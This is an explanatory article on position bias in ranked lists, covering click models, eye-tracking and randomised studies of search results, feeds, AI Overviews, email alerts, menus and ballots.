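# How people use algorithmic rankings: attention to top, middle and bottom ranked options

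## What is an algorithmic ranking, and how is attention to it measured?

An algorithmic ranking is a list of options that a computer program has put in order. Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, social feeds rank posts and hiring systems rank job applicants. A person then reads some of the list and chooses from it. How people read matters to the person choosing, who may miss a good option further down, and to whoever is on the list, since an applicant whose file nobody opens has no chance of the job. Much of the research comes from web search, and studies of marketplaces and hiring have adopted its terms.

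### From scores to a list

The ranker is the algorithm that scores and sorts the options. *Equity vs. Equality* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. When a request arrives, the ranker estimates how relevant each item is to the user, sorts the items by that estimate, and shows the top few.

In algorithmic rankings, relevance is usually expressed as a probability. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six applicants for a software engineering job, with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find that applicant relevant. Similarly, a web page's score estimates the share of people typing a given query, such as "tallest mountain in New York", whom the page would help.

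Sorting results by predicted relevance is called the probability ranking principle. Suppose a reader looks at the top place with probability 0.9 and at a lower place with probability 0.3, and the ranker has two results to put there, with relevance 0.8 and 0.6. With the more relevant result on top, the reader sees 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.90 relevant results on average, compared with 0.78 the other way round. Putting any out-of-order pair in order brings a similar gain, so the fully sorted list is best. Singh and Joachims point out that this holds for any pattern of attention that decreases with rank. If people read every place with equal care, the order would not affect the average number of relevant results they see.

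Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. According to Robertson, the main problem is that it treats each document independently of the rest. Three near-identical pages about the same mountain can all score highly, although the second and third add nothing for someone who has read the first.

Sorting also throws away the size of the gaps. The six applicants lie within 0.05 of one another, but somebody has to be sixth. Under a drop-off that researchers commonly assume, where attention is proportional to 1/log(1 + rank), the sixth applicant gets about 36% of the attention that the first one gets. (That curve is a convention for scoring rankings, not a measurement of employers.)

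### Examining, judging and choosing

Working through a list involves examination, judgement and choice. Examination means looking at an option closely enough to judge it. Judgement is the opinion the person then forms, and choice is the action that follows, such as a click or an invitation to interview. An employer may open an application and think well of it but not invite the applicant because the interview slots have run out. Another applicant may get no invitation because the employer never opened the application. A record of invitations alone does not distinguish these two cases.

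Eye-tracking comes closest to measuring examination. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded students' gaze on Google results pages and counted fixations, moments of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the gaze rests on one spot. People take in very little information during the rapid jumps between fixations. A fixation shows where a person looked, but not what they thought. Eye-trackers also miss some looks. In this study, the tracker recorded a look at the top result before only 90.6% of clicks on it, though presumably nearly all of those participants had seen what they were clicking on.

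Most companies can't track every customer's eyes, so some log scrolling instead. Thumbtack, an online marketplace where people hire plumbers, cleaners and other professionals, counts a search result as viewed once it has appeared in full on the screen. Demsyn-Jones (2022) acknowledges in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* that this is only a rough measure of whether someone examined the result, because a visitor can scroll quickly past several professionals and seriously consider only one or two.

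Much of the research relies on clicks because they are easy to collect in enormous numbers. But a click depends on both which results a person examined and how they judged them, and that judgement is based on the short summary on the results page, since the person has not yet read the page behind it. Clicks on an option also depend on the other options shown with it. When Joachims and colleagues put weaker results at the top, participants clicked on results that were, on average, less relevant. The researchers therefore recommend interpreting clicks as comparisons between results. If a person skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third probably looked better. Preferences inferred this way matched those of human judges 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

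Downloads, shortlists and hires come after clicks. They usually take more effort than a click, so they reveal more about a person's judgement, but they are rarer and depend on other factors too. A download may not happen because the file is too large. A shortlist has a fixed number of places, so a good applicant can lose out to slightly better ones. A hire depends on the interview and on whether the candidate accepts. Similarly, a customer's message to a professional on Thumbtack leads to a match only if the professional wants the job. Someone with only hiring figures can't tell at which stage a low-ranked applicant lost out.

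### The click formula

The standard way to connect these stages is a product:

probability of a click = probability of examination × probability that the option appeals once examined

The simplest version, the position-based model, assumes that whether a person examines an option depends only on its place in the list, and that its appeal depends only on the option itself and the query. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) credits this assumption to earlier work by Richardson.

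Suppose two search results are equally good, and half of the people who examine each one click on it. If people examine rank 1 with probability 0.9 and rank 5 with probability 0.3, the result at rank 1 gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of searchers and the result at rank 5 gets clicks from 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. This threefold gap is a pure position effect, which is a change in attention or choice caused by an option's place in the list when the option itself stays the same. Position bias is a broader term for people's tendency to examine or choose higher-placed options more often than quality alone would explain.

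A missing click means different things at different ranks. By the same numbers, 85% of searchers don't click the result at rank 5: 70% of all searchers never look at it, and 15% look but aren't interested. So about four in five non-clicks at rank 5 come from people who never saw the result and have no opinion of it. At rank 1, about four in five non-clicks come from people who looked at the result and rejected it.

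The assumption that position and appeal are cleanly separate may well be wrong in places. Demsyn-Jones found that even in searches where at least ten professionals had appeared on the customer's screen, contacts still fell more steeply down the list than Thumbtack's estimate of quality did. Customers may have scrolled past the lower professionals without reading, or a low position may also have made those professionals look worse.

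### The cascade model

In the position-based model, each place has its own fixed chance of examination, whatever the other places contain. The cascade model instead describes a reader who starts at the top, considers each option in turn, and stops at the first satisfactory one. An employer who has one vacancy and invites the first acceptable applicant behaves like this. The chance that the reader clicks on the fifth option is then

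a₅ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × (1 − a₃) × (1 − a₄)

where each *a* is the appeal of the option at that rank. If all five options have an appeal of 0.5, the click rates run 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and about 3%.

The two models make different predictions when the higher-ranked options change. If the top four results are replaced with poor ones, each with an appeal of 0.1, the position-based model still gives the fifth result its 15%. Under the cascade model, about 66% of readers now reach rank 5, and a third of all readers click there. In that model, low ranks therefore get less attention when the ranker is better.

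*Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) shows that under the cascade model, the order of a given set of options doesn't affect the chance that a reader clicks on one of them. The reader continues down the list until they find a satisfactory option, if there is one, so sorting the options saves reading time but doesn't make success more likely.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, compared four hypotheses about position bias by changing the order of a major search engine's results and measuring how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks on the top results. From the fourth result onward, however, its predictions were worse than those of a baseline with no position bias, according to *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013).

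Thumbtack's data contradict the literal version of the cascade model. Some visitors stop before the end of the list without contacting anyone. A notable minority contact several professionals, and among customers who contact exactly two, about 30% write to the lower-ranked one first. The model can't represent a second click, so *CLAX* (2025), a paper on software for fitting models of this kind, follows the common workaround of giving any later click a tiny default probability. Other models let readers skip results or continue after a disappointing click. The cascade model is still a useful first approximation for someone who needs just one good answer, but a poor one for an employer comparing several candidates.

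### Why falling clicks prove little

Almost every ranked list gets fewer clicks toward the bottom. Rankers put the options people are predicted to like at the top, so even readers who examined every option with equal care would click less often on the lower ones. The decline in clicks is therefore not a direct measure of how much people neglect the lower options.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of this problem. It studies Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off work shifts, where workers can mark a job as a favourite to be notified whenever the firm posts a new shift for it. The platform recommends 16 jobs at a time. Its standard ranker predicts how likely the worker is to favourite each job and lists the top 16 from most to least likely. Across about 814,000 displayed recommendations, the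 probability of favouriting fell by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16.

Some of the 10-point gradient may well come from position, but the data can't show how much. The ranker sorts by predicted favouriting, which is also what the gradient measures, so if the predictions are any good, the rate has to fall down the list however workers spread their attention. Sekiya and colleagues did not randomise the order within the list, and they describe the gradient as "descriptive evidence consistent with position bias, not as causal position effects".

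More data of the same kind would not separate the effect of a page's position from the effect of its appeal. Suppose page A always appears at rank 1 and gets clicks from 45% of searchers, while page B always appears at rank 5 and gets 15%. Searchers might examine rank 1 at a rate of 0.9 and rank 5 at a rate of 0.3, with both pages having an appeal of 0.5. The same click rates would result if searchers examined both ranks at a rate of 0.9 and the appeal was 0.5 for A and about 0.17 for B. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves a general version of this for a family of click models popular in industry. If each document only ever appears at one rank, and documents at different ranks have nothing in common that the model could use, infinitely many combinations of position effect and relevance explain the clicks equally well.

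Their analysis also gives two ways to separate the effect of position from the effect of the document itself. One is to show the same document at different ranks. Each document doesn't have to appear at every rank, as long as a chain of shared documents links all the ranks. The other is to compare similar documents at different ranks, such as two applicants with nearly identical CVs in third and twelfth place. This second method doesn't require an experiment, but its accuracy depends on how well the recorded features describe the documents. If employers can see something missing from the data, such as the tone of a cover letter, and the better letters tend to rank higher, the estimated effect of position will include the effect of the letters.

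### Changing the order on purpose

The most direct remedy is to randomize the order for some share of searches. Over enough of these searches, the average quality of the options is the same at every position, so any remaining difference in clicks comes from position. But the people searching get bad lists. Demsyn-Jones also warns that visitors who notice that the order makes no sense may stop trusting it and start reading differently. The experiment would then measure how people read random lists rather than ordinary ones.

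Thumbtack chose a milder intervention and swapped only one pair of results per search. For each search in half of its traffic, it drew one of eleven swaps, which were the ten adjacent pairs from ranks 1 and 2 to ranks 10 and 11, plus a longer swap between ranks 11 and 19. Suppose that professional A normally ranks first and B second. At rank 1, 10% of customers contact A and 8% contact B. At rank 2, 6% contact A and 4.8% contact B. Both professionals have held both ranks, so their quality cancels out, and the ratio of the totals (10.8 to 18) means that second place is worth 0.6 of first place. If swapping ranks 2 and 3 gives a ratio of two thirds, third place is worth 0.4 of first place (0.6 × 2/3), and so on down the list. Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the effect of position doesn't vary with the query or the quality of the professional.

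Under the programme, the share of visitors who contacted at least one professional was only 0.47% lower than in the untouched half of the traffic, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.09). The position effect was large in the first few ranks, but much smaller than Thumbtack had estimated from its earlier, non-randomised data. The company had been making the mistake described in the Timee paper, and as a result its ranker had given low-placed professionals too much credit for the contacts they won.

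Reversing the whole list tests whether people follow position or quality. Joachims and colleagues did this in one condition and swapped only the top two results in another, using software that reordered Google's results before participants saw them. No participant suspected any manipulation. Judges separately assessed the same results in shuffled order, which gave a measure of quality independent of Google's ranking. In the normal order, the average click fell at rank 2.66. Reversal would leave that figure unchanged if people followed position alone, and would move it to about 8.3 on a page of ten if they followed quality alone. It moved to 4.03, so both clearly mattered. Position seems to have mattered more, although only 22 people took part across the three conditions. Participants who got the reversed list also scanned more of it, so the reversal changed the reading habits it was meant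 to measure.

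## How far down a page of results do people look?

On the plain pages of ten links that search engines showed in the 2000s, people usually looked at the first two results, often read to the bottom of the screen, and scrolled to the rest much less often. These findings come from old studies in which most participants were students at desktop computers and no AI-written answer appeared above the links. But those studies tracked where people looked, whereas the larger recent studies record only what people chose.

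### Ten links on a screen

Before reordering any results, Joachims and colleagues watched people use Google with its usual ranking. They got usable eye-tracking recordings from 29 Cornell students, who typed their own queries to answer ten questions. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and five asked for a fact, such as the star of the original *Time Machine* film.

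The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, and they usually reached both within their first few fixations. After that, attention fell faster, with a clear break around rank 6 or 7. Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. The students looked at the results below the break fairly evenly. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the effort of scrolling, and rank has less influence on people who have already scrolled.

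The recordings also show what the students had looked at before they clicked. Before clicking on the top result, they had looked at the second result 57% of the time, the third 30% of the time and the fifth 9% of the time. So for roughly four in ten clicks on the top result, the eye-tracker recorded no look at the second (the true share is probably a bit lower, since the eye-tracker missed some looks). Before clicking on the fifth result, students had usually looked at much of the list above it, including the third result 82% of the time, but they had looked at the sixth only 18% of the time.

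The top two results got similar numbers of looks, but the first got far more clicks. To check whether it was simply better, the researchers compared the clicks with the independent judges' assessments. They counted the cases in the experiment's second phase where a participant clicked on exactly one of the two. With Google's normal order, the first result got 19 of 20 such clicks when the judges preferred it, and 5 of 7 when they preferred the second. With the top two results swapped, the result shown first got 10 of 17 clicks when the judges preferred the one shown second.

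Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, meaning that people trust the ranker and so favour high-placed options among those they have seen. However, the counts are small and don't show that each participant had looked at both results, so some may have clicked on the first without reading the second.

People made weaker choices from reversed lists, an effect the researchers called "quality bias." Judges ranked the results on each page, with 1 as the best. For clicks in the top five places, the clicked result's average rank was 2.67 when the list was normal or had its top two results swapped, and 3.27 when the whole list was reversed.

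### More reading, less success

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported on the same design of normal, swapped and reversed results. The 2005 paper's five authors all worked on this one too, so the two are probably not independent evidence. Participants who got worse results examined them more closely but still succeeded less often. The 2005 results hint at the same pattern, since reversing the list cut the average number of clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64 even though participants scanned more results.

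Another experiment from 2007 helps explain why the extra reading didn't help. Guan and Cutrell, in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, took pages from Microsoft's MSN Search, each with one best result for the task, and moved that result to position 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. Eighteen people with usable recordings each did twelve searches, half to reach a particular website and half to find a fact. The table shows what share of people looked at the best result and what share clicked on it during their first visit to the page.

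| Position of the best result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website search: looked at it | 100% | 89% | 72% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Website search: clicked on it | 78% | 83% | 39% | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Fact search: looked at it | 94% | 94% | 89% | 44% | 39% | 22% |
| Fact search: clicked on it | 89% | 33% | 17% | 17% | 6% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 18 people, so 6% is one person, but the overall pattern is clear. Participants looked at 3.5 results on average when the best one was at the top, and 6.1 when it was in eighth place. They evidently noticed that the top results weren't right and read on, but usually not far enough to reach the eighth. Averaged over both kinds of search, the share who clicked on the best result fell from 84% when it was first to 11% when it was eighth.

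People also passed over good results that they had seen. When the best result was in fourth place, participants looked at it 89% of the time but clicked on it only 17% of the time. When it was in fourth place or lower, they clicked on the top result instead in 46% of searches.

Guan and Cutrell suspect that people strongly trusted the search engine's order, even over their own impression of the results. But uncertainty about which result was right could explain at least part of this behavior. A short summary usually makes it obvious whether a link leads to the right website, while someone looking for a fact often can't tell which page contains it. That person can try the top page in a few seconds and then come back. The figures cover only the first visit to the results page, so anyone who did this would count as having missed the target.

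### Is it the place or the page?

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, had a larger sample and a cleaner check on quality, but no eye-tracker. Thirty science undergraduates in Dublin answered 16 computing questions, such as who invented the Java programming language, using what they believed was Google. It was an imitation that showed stored results, sometimes in the normal order and sometimes in reverse. Another 14 students ranked a shuffled sample of the same results. Their average ranking agreed closely with Google's (r² = 0.91), so the reversed lists did put the less promising results on top.

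Google's top result got 70% of first clicks in the normal order, but only 10% when the list was reversed and it appeared at the bottom. Google's tenth result rose from 2% in its usual place to 41% at the top. Results in the middle got about the same share in both orders. A few people clearly read to the bottom and picked the best result, but most didn't. The experiment didn't use eye-tracking, so it can't show how many people saw that result and passed it over.

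Ten years after Pan's paper, German researchers ran the experiment again. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018), tested 25 students in Hamburg, each of whom saw either normal, swapped or reversed Google results for ten tasks. They confirmed that people work harder on a bad list:

| | Normal | Top two swapped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
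| Time on the results page per task | 16.5 s | 23.4 s | 37.6 s |
| Fixations per results page | 57 | 80 | 140 |
| Clicks per results page | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The difference in clicks could be chance. Reversing the list also put Google's ninth and tenth results in the top two places, and those places still got about as many fixations as in the normal list. People apparently look at the top two results about as much whatever they are.

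Pan and colleagues found that position strongly biased people's choices, even toward less relevant results. In the Hamburg replication, position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had by far the larger influence on what they clicked. Google's best result got about 80% of first clicks when it was shown at the top of the page, about 55% in second place, and about 50% at the bottom.

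That last figure is five times the one from Dublin. Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that the Hamburg students may have been unusually good searchers, since most studied library and information management or something similar, and some may have taken courses on web searching. They also suggest that people in general may have become more skilled. The set-up may matter just as much. Students in Dublin could type another query if they disliked the results, but the Hamburg researchers had fixed the page for each task, so students there could find something better only by reading further down.

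The measure of relevance is also a problem. The Hamburg students rated the results right after each task, while Pan's team had used outside judges. The researchers consider this a strength, because relevance depends on the person searching. But someone who has just found the answer on a page will rate that page's summary as relevant, which makes it look as if relevance drove the click. It is plausible that position affects where people look more than what they finally choose, but a study of 25 people who rated their own results is weak evidence that users trust Google less than they did.

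### A feed has no right answer

Social feeds differ from search results because nobody has typed a question, and a person can enjoy several posts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether rank still matters there. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular, the site's feed of trending posts, with ten posts in each screenshot. For each of three different sets of posts, participants had two minutes to pick one to three that they would like to read more about.

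The researchers rotated the order of each set of posts to separate the effect of rank from that of content. One participant saw posts 1 to 10 in order, another saw posts 2 to 10 followed by post 1, and so on, so every post could appear at every rank while mostly keeping the same neighbours. If rank had no effect, each position would get about 10% of the selections. The actual shares, from top to bottom, were 13.3%, 10.8%, 10.7%, 11.5%, 10.3%, 9.6%, 8.3%, 8.4%, 8.2% and 9.0%.

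Chan and colleagues report about 40% less engagement for posts in the lower half of a feed than for the top post. This is a difference in odds, meaning the chance that someone picks a post divided by the chance that they don't. Participants picked the top post in about 36% of feeds and a given post in the lower half in about 23%, a drop of roughly a third. Moving a post from the lower half to the top raises the odds of selection by about two thirds. That is a larger effect than a participant's stated interest in the post's topic, which raised the odds by 40%, but a smaller one than regular reading of the community it came from, which roughly doubled them.

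When asked how they had chosen, 94% of participants named the content of the posts and only 4.6% named position. Their ratings of the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality didn't vary detectably with rank. Showing or hiding the number of upvotes and comments also made no clear difference, although those numbers might matter more on a feed that mixes popular posts with obscure ones.

The decline is much gentler than on the reversed search pages in Dublin. One likely reason is that people stop searching once they have an answer, while these participants could choose up to three posts and picked 2.7 on average. They also had only ten posts to look through, and the task gave them a reason to keep reading. On a real feed, users never scroll to many of the posts. The experiment measures the effect of rank among posts that people could easily see, so it probably understates the disadvantage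 of a low rank there.

### When an AI summary comes first

Google now often shows an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to its sources, above the ordinary search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that about 42% of their participants' searches triggered one, and that more than 80% of these summaries appeared above all the ordinary results.

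Their study is a randomised experiment on people's everyday searches, so it is much better evidence than a comparison of searches with and without summaries. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. In one randomly chosen group of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 used Google as normal. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

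In searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary, unpaid links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. People made no such clicks in 72% of searches with the summary visible and 54% with it hidden. When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked at similar rates (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Agarwal and Sen later reported updated figures, which put the loss of clicks at 39.8%, and said that links inside the summaries brought in only about 8% of all clicks.

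The experiment also shows which links lose out when the summary is at the top of the page:

| Place among the ordinary results | Clicks per search, summary hidden | Clicks per search, summary shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

As far as the rounded figures show, each of these four places loses half of its clicks or somewhat more. Agarwal and Sen emphasise that the highest-ranked results lose the most clicks, which is true in absolute numbers because those results had the most to begin with. But the summary seems to reduce clicks by roughly the same proportion at each place, so a site in third place can't count on escaping the loss.

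Summaries lower on the page had no visible effect on clicks. People made 0.68 clicks per search with them and 0.69 without. The experiment didn't test whether moving a summary down would restore the traffic. Google decides where each summary goes, and it may put them lower for searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

Thubron, in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, describes an earlier Pew Research Center analysis with a similar result. In a month of browsing by 900 American adults, people were much less likely to click on a link when a summary appeared. This comparison could mislead if summaries tend to appear for simple questions that need no click, but in Agarwal and Sen's data this was a minor problem. With summaries hidden, people clicked almost as often in the searches that would have had one (0.61) as in the rest (0.66).

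None of this shows how far down people look, since someone who has read a satisfactory answer has little reason to look further or click. The two groups gave Google nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. So the people who saw the summaries clicked less but felt neither better nor worse off than the other group. Satisfaction ratings can't show whether they would have learned something more accurate from the pages they skipped.

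In a third group, the extension sent people to Google's AI Mode, where a chatbot replaces the ordinary results page. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group over all its searches. This is only a rough indication, because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it.

Being first also affects how much a summary sways people who go on to read the text below it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash, and asked them to imagine buying each one for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and again after seeing the other. The researchers had edited the summaries to be uniformly positive or negative,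 so that they sometimes contradicted the reviews.

The summary moved people's attitudes toward its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when people saw them first. Participants didn't fully notice the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%.

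Everyone in this experiment had to read both sources, so it tested the effect of reading order, not whether people choose to read on. Shoppers on a real page can stop after the summary. The experiment suggests that reviews work well as a correction to a misleading summary, but they are further down the page, where shoppers who stop early won't see them. Real summaries are usually more balanced than the edited ones in the experiment, so they probably influence shoppers less.

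### When an AI agent reads the results

Some people now have an AI agent search the web and write an answer with citations. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, examined 129 everyday questions that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had answered using searches that returned five pages each. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. As with the Timee data, this 42-point gap reflects both position and quality. To isolate position, the researchers kept the rest of each search record fixed, swapped two pages that supported the same fact, and had the model write the answer again. The higher place raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In 56 new pairs the effect was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from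 −5.4 to +5.4. Only a minority of the swaps moved a page between first and fifth place, so these figures don't show exactly how much of the 42-point gap comes from rank. They do suggest that the raw gap overstates the effect of position several times over. A small effect is plausible because the model receives text from all five pages, whereas a person has to scroll and click to read the same text.

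## Do the lowest options get more attention than the middle ones?

In several experiments, people chose the last option in a list more often than the ones just above it, and the middle options least often. This departs from the cascade model, in which a reader starts at the top and stops at the first satisfactory option, so no option can get more attention than the one above it. The last option's advantage is usually smaller than the first option's, and it probably depends on people reaching the end of the list.

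### Economists and their email alerts

The central experiment studied economists who subscribe to New Economics Papers (NEP), a free service that emails them lists of new research papers in their field. An algorithm sorts the papers by estimated value, then a volunteer editor picks the relevant ones and often adjusts the order. Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, used 577 of these emails from 29 fields. They left about two thirds unchanged and randomly shuffled the papers in the rest before sending them. Subscribers didn't know about the experiment and could download as many papers as they liked. The researchers counted the downloads from each email for about two years.

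In a revised paper with the same title, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) reanalysed the 530 alerts that had at least four papers. The table shows the average downloads per paper.

| Place in the alert | Usual order (350 alerts) | Random order (180 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.42 | 7.33 |
| Second | 6.88 | 5.85 |
| Second from last | 4.78 | 5.02 |
| Last | 5.81 | 6.35 |
| All papers | 5.35 | 5.16 |

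In the shuffled alerts, where quality can't explain the differences, the first paper still got the most attention. The last paper got the next most, slightly more than the second paper and 26% more than the second-to-last.

However, the table exaggerates the lead of first place. Its bottom row counts every paper equally, so long alerts dominate it, and their papers get fewer downloads each. Novarese and Wilson compared each first paper with the average for its own alert and found a lead of 28% when the order was random, rather than the 42% that the table suggests. The comparison between the last paper and the one above it doesn't have this problem, because every alert contributes one of each.

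### Why fatigue and trust are not enough

The extra downloads for the last paper matter mainly because they test two popular explanations for the advantage of the first.

Fatigue and trust in the order could each explain why downloads fall further down the list. Readers may tire as they work down it, so that each further download takes more effort and they are most tired at the last paper. They may also trust the order and expect the last paper to be the weakest. Under either explanation, or both together, downloads should fall or stay level from each place to the next. But downloads rose at the last place, and in the shuffled alerts this wasn't because better papers had been put there. So fatigue and trust can't fully explain the pattern, even together.

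Fatigue may still reduce downloads all the way down the list, while something about the end adds a few back. The argument against fatigue also assumes that everyone reads downward. If some readers started at the bottom and tired on the way up, fatigue alone could explain why both ends of the list get more downloads than the middle.

Harris and colleagues checked this possibility using the time of each download. In the 2,876 cases where someone downloaded three or more papers from the same alert, they went strictly down the list 67% of the time, strictly up 6%, and back and forth 27%. So upward readers seem too few to account for the extra downloads at the bottom, but quite a lot of people go down the list and then return to something they had passed.

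A possible explanation is that someone who reads to the end before deciding has the last paper in front of them, but has to scroll back to reach the ones in the middle. Memory may add to this effect, since people tend to remember the first and last items of a series best. The timing data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they show only when people downloaded papers, not what they looked at between downloads.

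Harris and colleagues also estimated each subscriber's pattern separately, and put the share who became less likely to download as they moved down a shuffled list, until the chance rose again at the last paper, at 72%. This would mean that most subscribers favour both ends of the list, but the figure is probably too high. Subscribers who downloaded anything from an alert took fewer than two papers on average. With so little data on each person, a model tends to produce estimates close to the average pattern, which here was also a decline followed by a rise at the last paper.

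### Does the length of the list matter?

Novarese and Wilson found a sharp contrast between short and long alerts. The table shows how many more downloads the first and last papers got than those between them when the order was random, after adjusting for features such as title length.

| Length of the alert | First paper | Last paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 11 papers | +0.8 (not significant) | +0.6 (not significant) |
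| 12 or more papers | +2.4 | +0.9 |

They concluded that in short lists the first paper does well only because it is usually better, but that in long lists people start to favour both ends for other reasons, perhaps because they switch to simpler ways of choosing.

The evidence that longer lists bring a bigger advantage is reasonably good for first place but much weaker for last place. The shuffled group included only 83 short alerts, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected, and the estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 are close together. Even in the short alerts, the last paper got more downloads than the one above it, though the difference was barely statistically significant in the main analysis.

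Shuffling also raised downloads of the interior papers in short alerts by about 0.9 each. Subscribers may have noticed the odd order and read more carefully, as people did with reversed search results. If so, position might matter more in a short list that looks normal. The researchers also didn't randomize the length of the alerts. Busy fields produce longer ones, possibly with weaker papers, so Harris and colleagues are careful not to rely much on the comparison between short and long alerts.

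A second email list comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation that sends its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers every Monday. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied 2,110 papers from two years of these emails. At the time, the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, so it was effectively random. Compared with papers between third place and second from last, the first paper got roughly 35% more views of its web page and 32% more downloads. The last paper got roughly 9% more views and 16% more downloads, and it gained both in emails with 7 to 20 papers and in longer ones.

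Feenberg and colleagues criticise the NEP experiment because few people read its alerts and because the alerts normally list the best papers first, which gives subscribers a reason to favour the top. The second criticism is fair for first place, but it makes the extra attention to last place more striking, since subscribers who have learned to trust the order should avoid the bottom. NBER subscribers favoured both ends even though they had no such reason to trust the order.

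Their preferred explanation is that busy readers skim, looking at a few places that stand out and neglecting the rest. The advantage of first place was somewhat smaller in July and August, when academics may have more time, but the summer estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Papers in first place also later received about 27% more citations. Papers in last place had no clear gain in citations, so their extra readers may have been less committed, but the data are also compatible with a citation gain as large as the gain in downloads.

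### Menus and ballots

Novarese and Wilson report that Murphy, Hofacker and Mizerski (2006) randomised the order of items on a restaurant's website and found that items at both the top and the bottom had an advantage.

In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) gave each of 240 students in Jerusalem one of four versions of a printed pizzeria menu, which moved dishes between the ends and the middle of each category. Each student picked an appetiser, a main course, a soft drink and a dessert, and one student won the meal they had chosen. The same dishes got 56% of the choices when they were at or near an end of their category and 44% when they were at or near the middle.

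The researchers repeated the test in a small Tel Aviv café, which alternated between two menus over 30 days and recorded 951 orders. Orders split 55% to 45% in favor of positions near the end, so items placed there got about 20% more orders. When the café's three categories were analyzed separately, the effect was statistically significant in only one. The results are still valuable because real customers were spending their own money.

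In the student experiment, the first and last dishes did about equally well, while in the email alerts first place had a clear lead. A likely reason for the difference is that a menu category has only four to ten items, all visible at once, so reading to the end takes almost no effort. The gain for last place also appeared in the shortest categories, which is another reason to doubt that bottom-position effects need a long list.

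Ballots are also short, and the law often requires their order to be random or close to it. Novarese and Wilson report that Meredith and Salant (2011) found an advantage for the candidate listed first and fewer votes for the candidate in the median position. This suggests that support doesn't fall with every position down the ballot, though it doesn't show that the last candidate gains votes. Harris and colleagues note that Meredith and Salant, after studying elections with several winners, rejected the usual explanation for the first candidate's advantage, which is that voters stop at the first acceptable name.

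Dayan and Bar-Hillel review several studies in which people preferred the middle option, for example when choosing among identical products or picking a stall in a public toilet. Novarese and Wilson describe an eye-tracking experiment in which people shown a grid of snacks tended to look at and choose the ones in the top left corner or the middle. People usually read a list line by line, but a grid or a row of identical products has no obvious reading order. The disadvantage of the middle therefore seems to come from how people work through a list, and may not apply to a shop that shows its products in a grid.

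### When should the last option gain?

The last option may gain because people pause there or remember it, but only among people who reach it, so the same habit can produce a visible bottom-position effect in one list and none in another. Suppose that people who reach the end of a list are 25% more likely to choose the last option than one they pass on the way. If 90% of readers reach the middle and 80% reach the end, the last option has a higher relative chance of being chosen than the middle one (0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0, against 0.9). If 50% reach the middle and only 10% reach the end, its relative chance is much lower (0.125, against 0.5).

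The lowest options should most often get more attention than the middle ones in lists whose end is easy to see or reach, such as a menu, a ballot or a shortlist of eight candidates. The effect should also be stronger when people compare options before choosing, because someone who stops at the first good option won't see the ones below it. In a search with hundreds of results, the last one gains nothing from its position if nobody opens the final page. The tenth result might get slightly more attention for being at the bottom of the first page, but many people never scroll that far.

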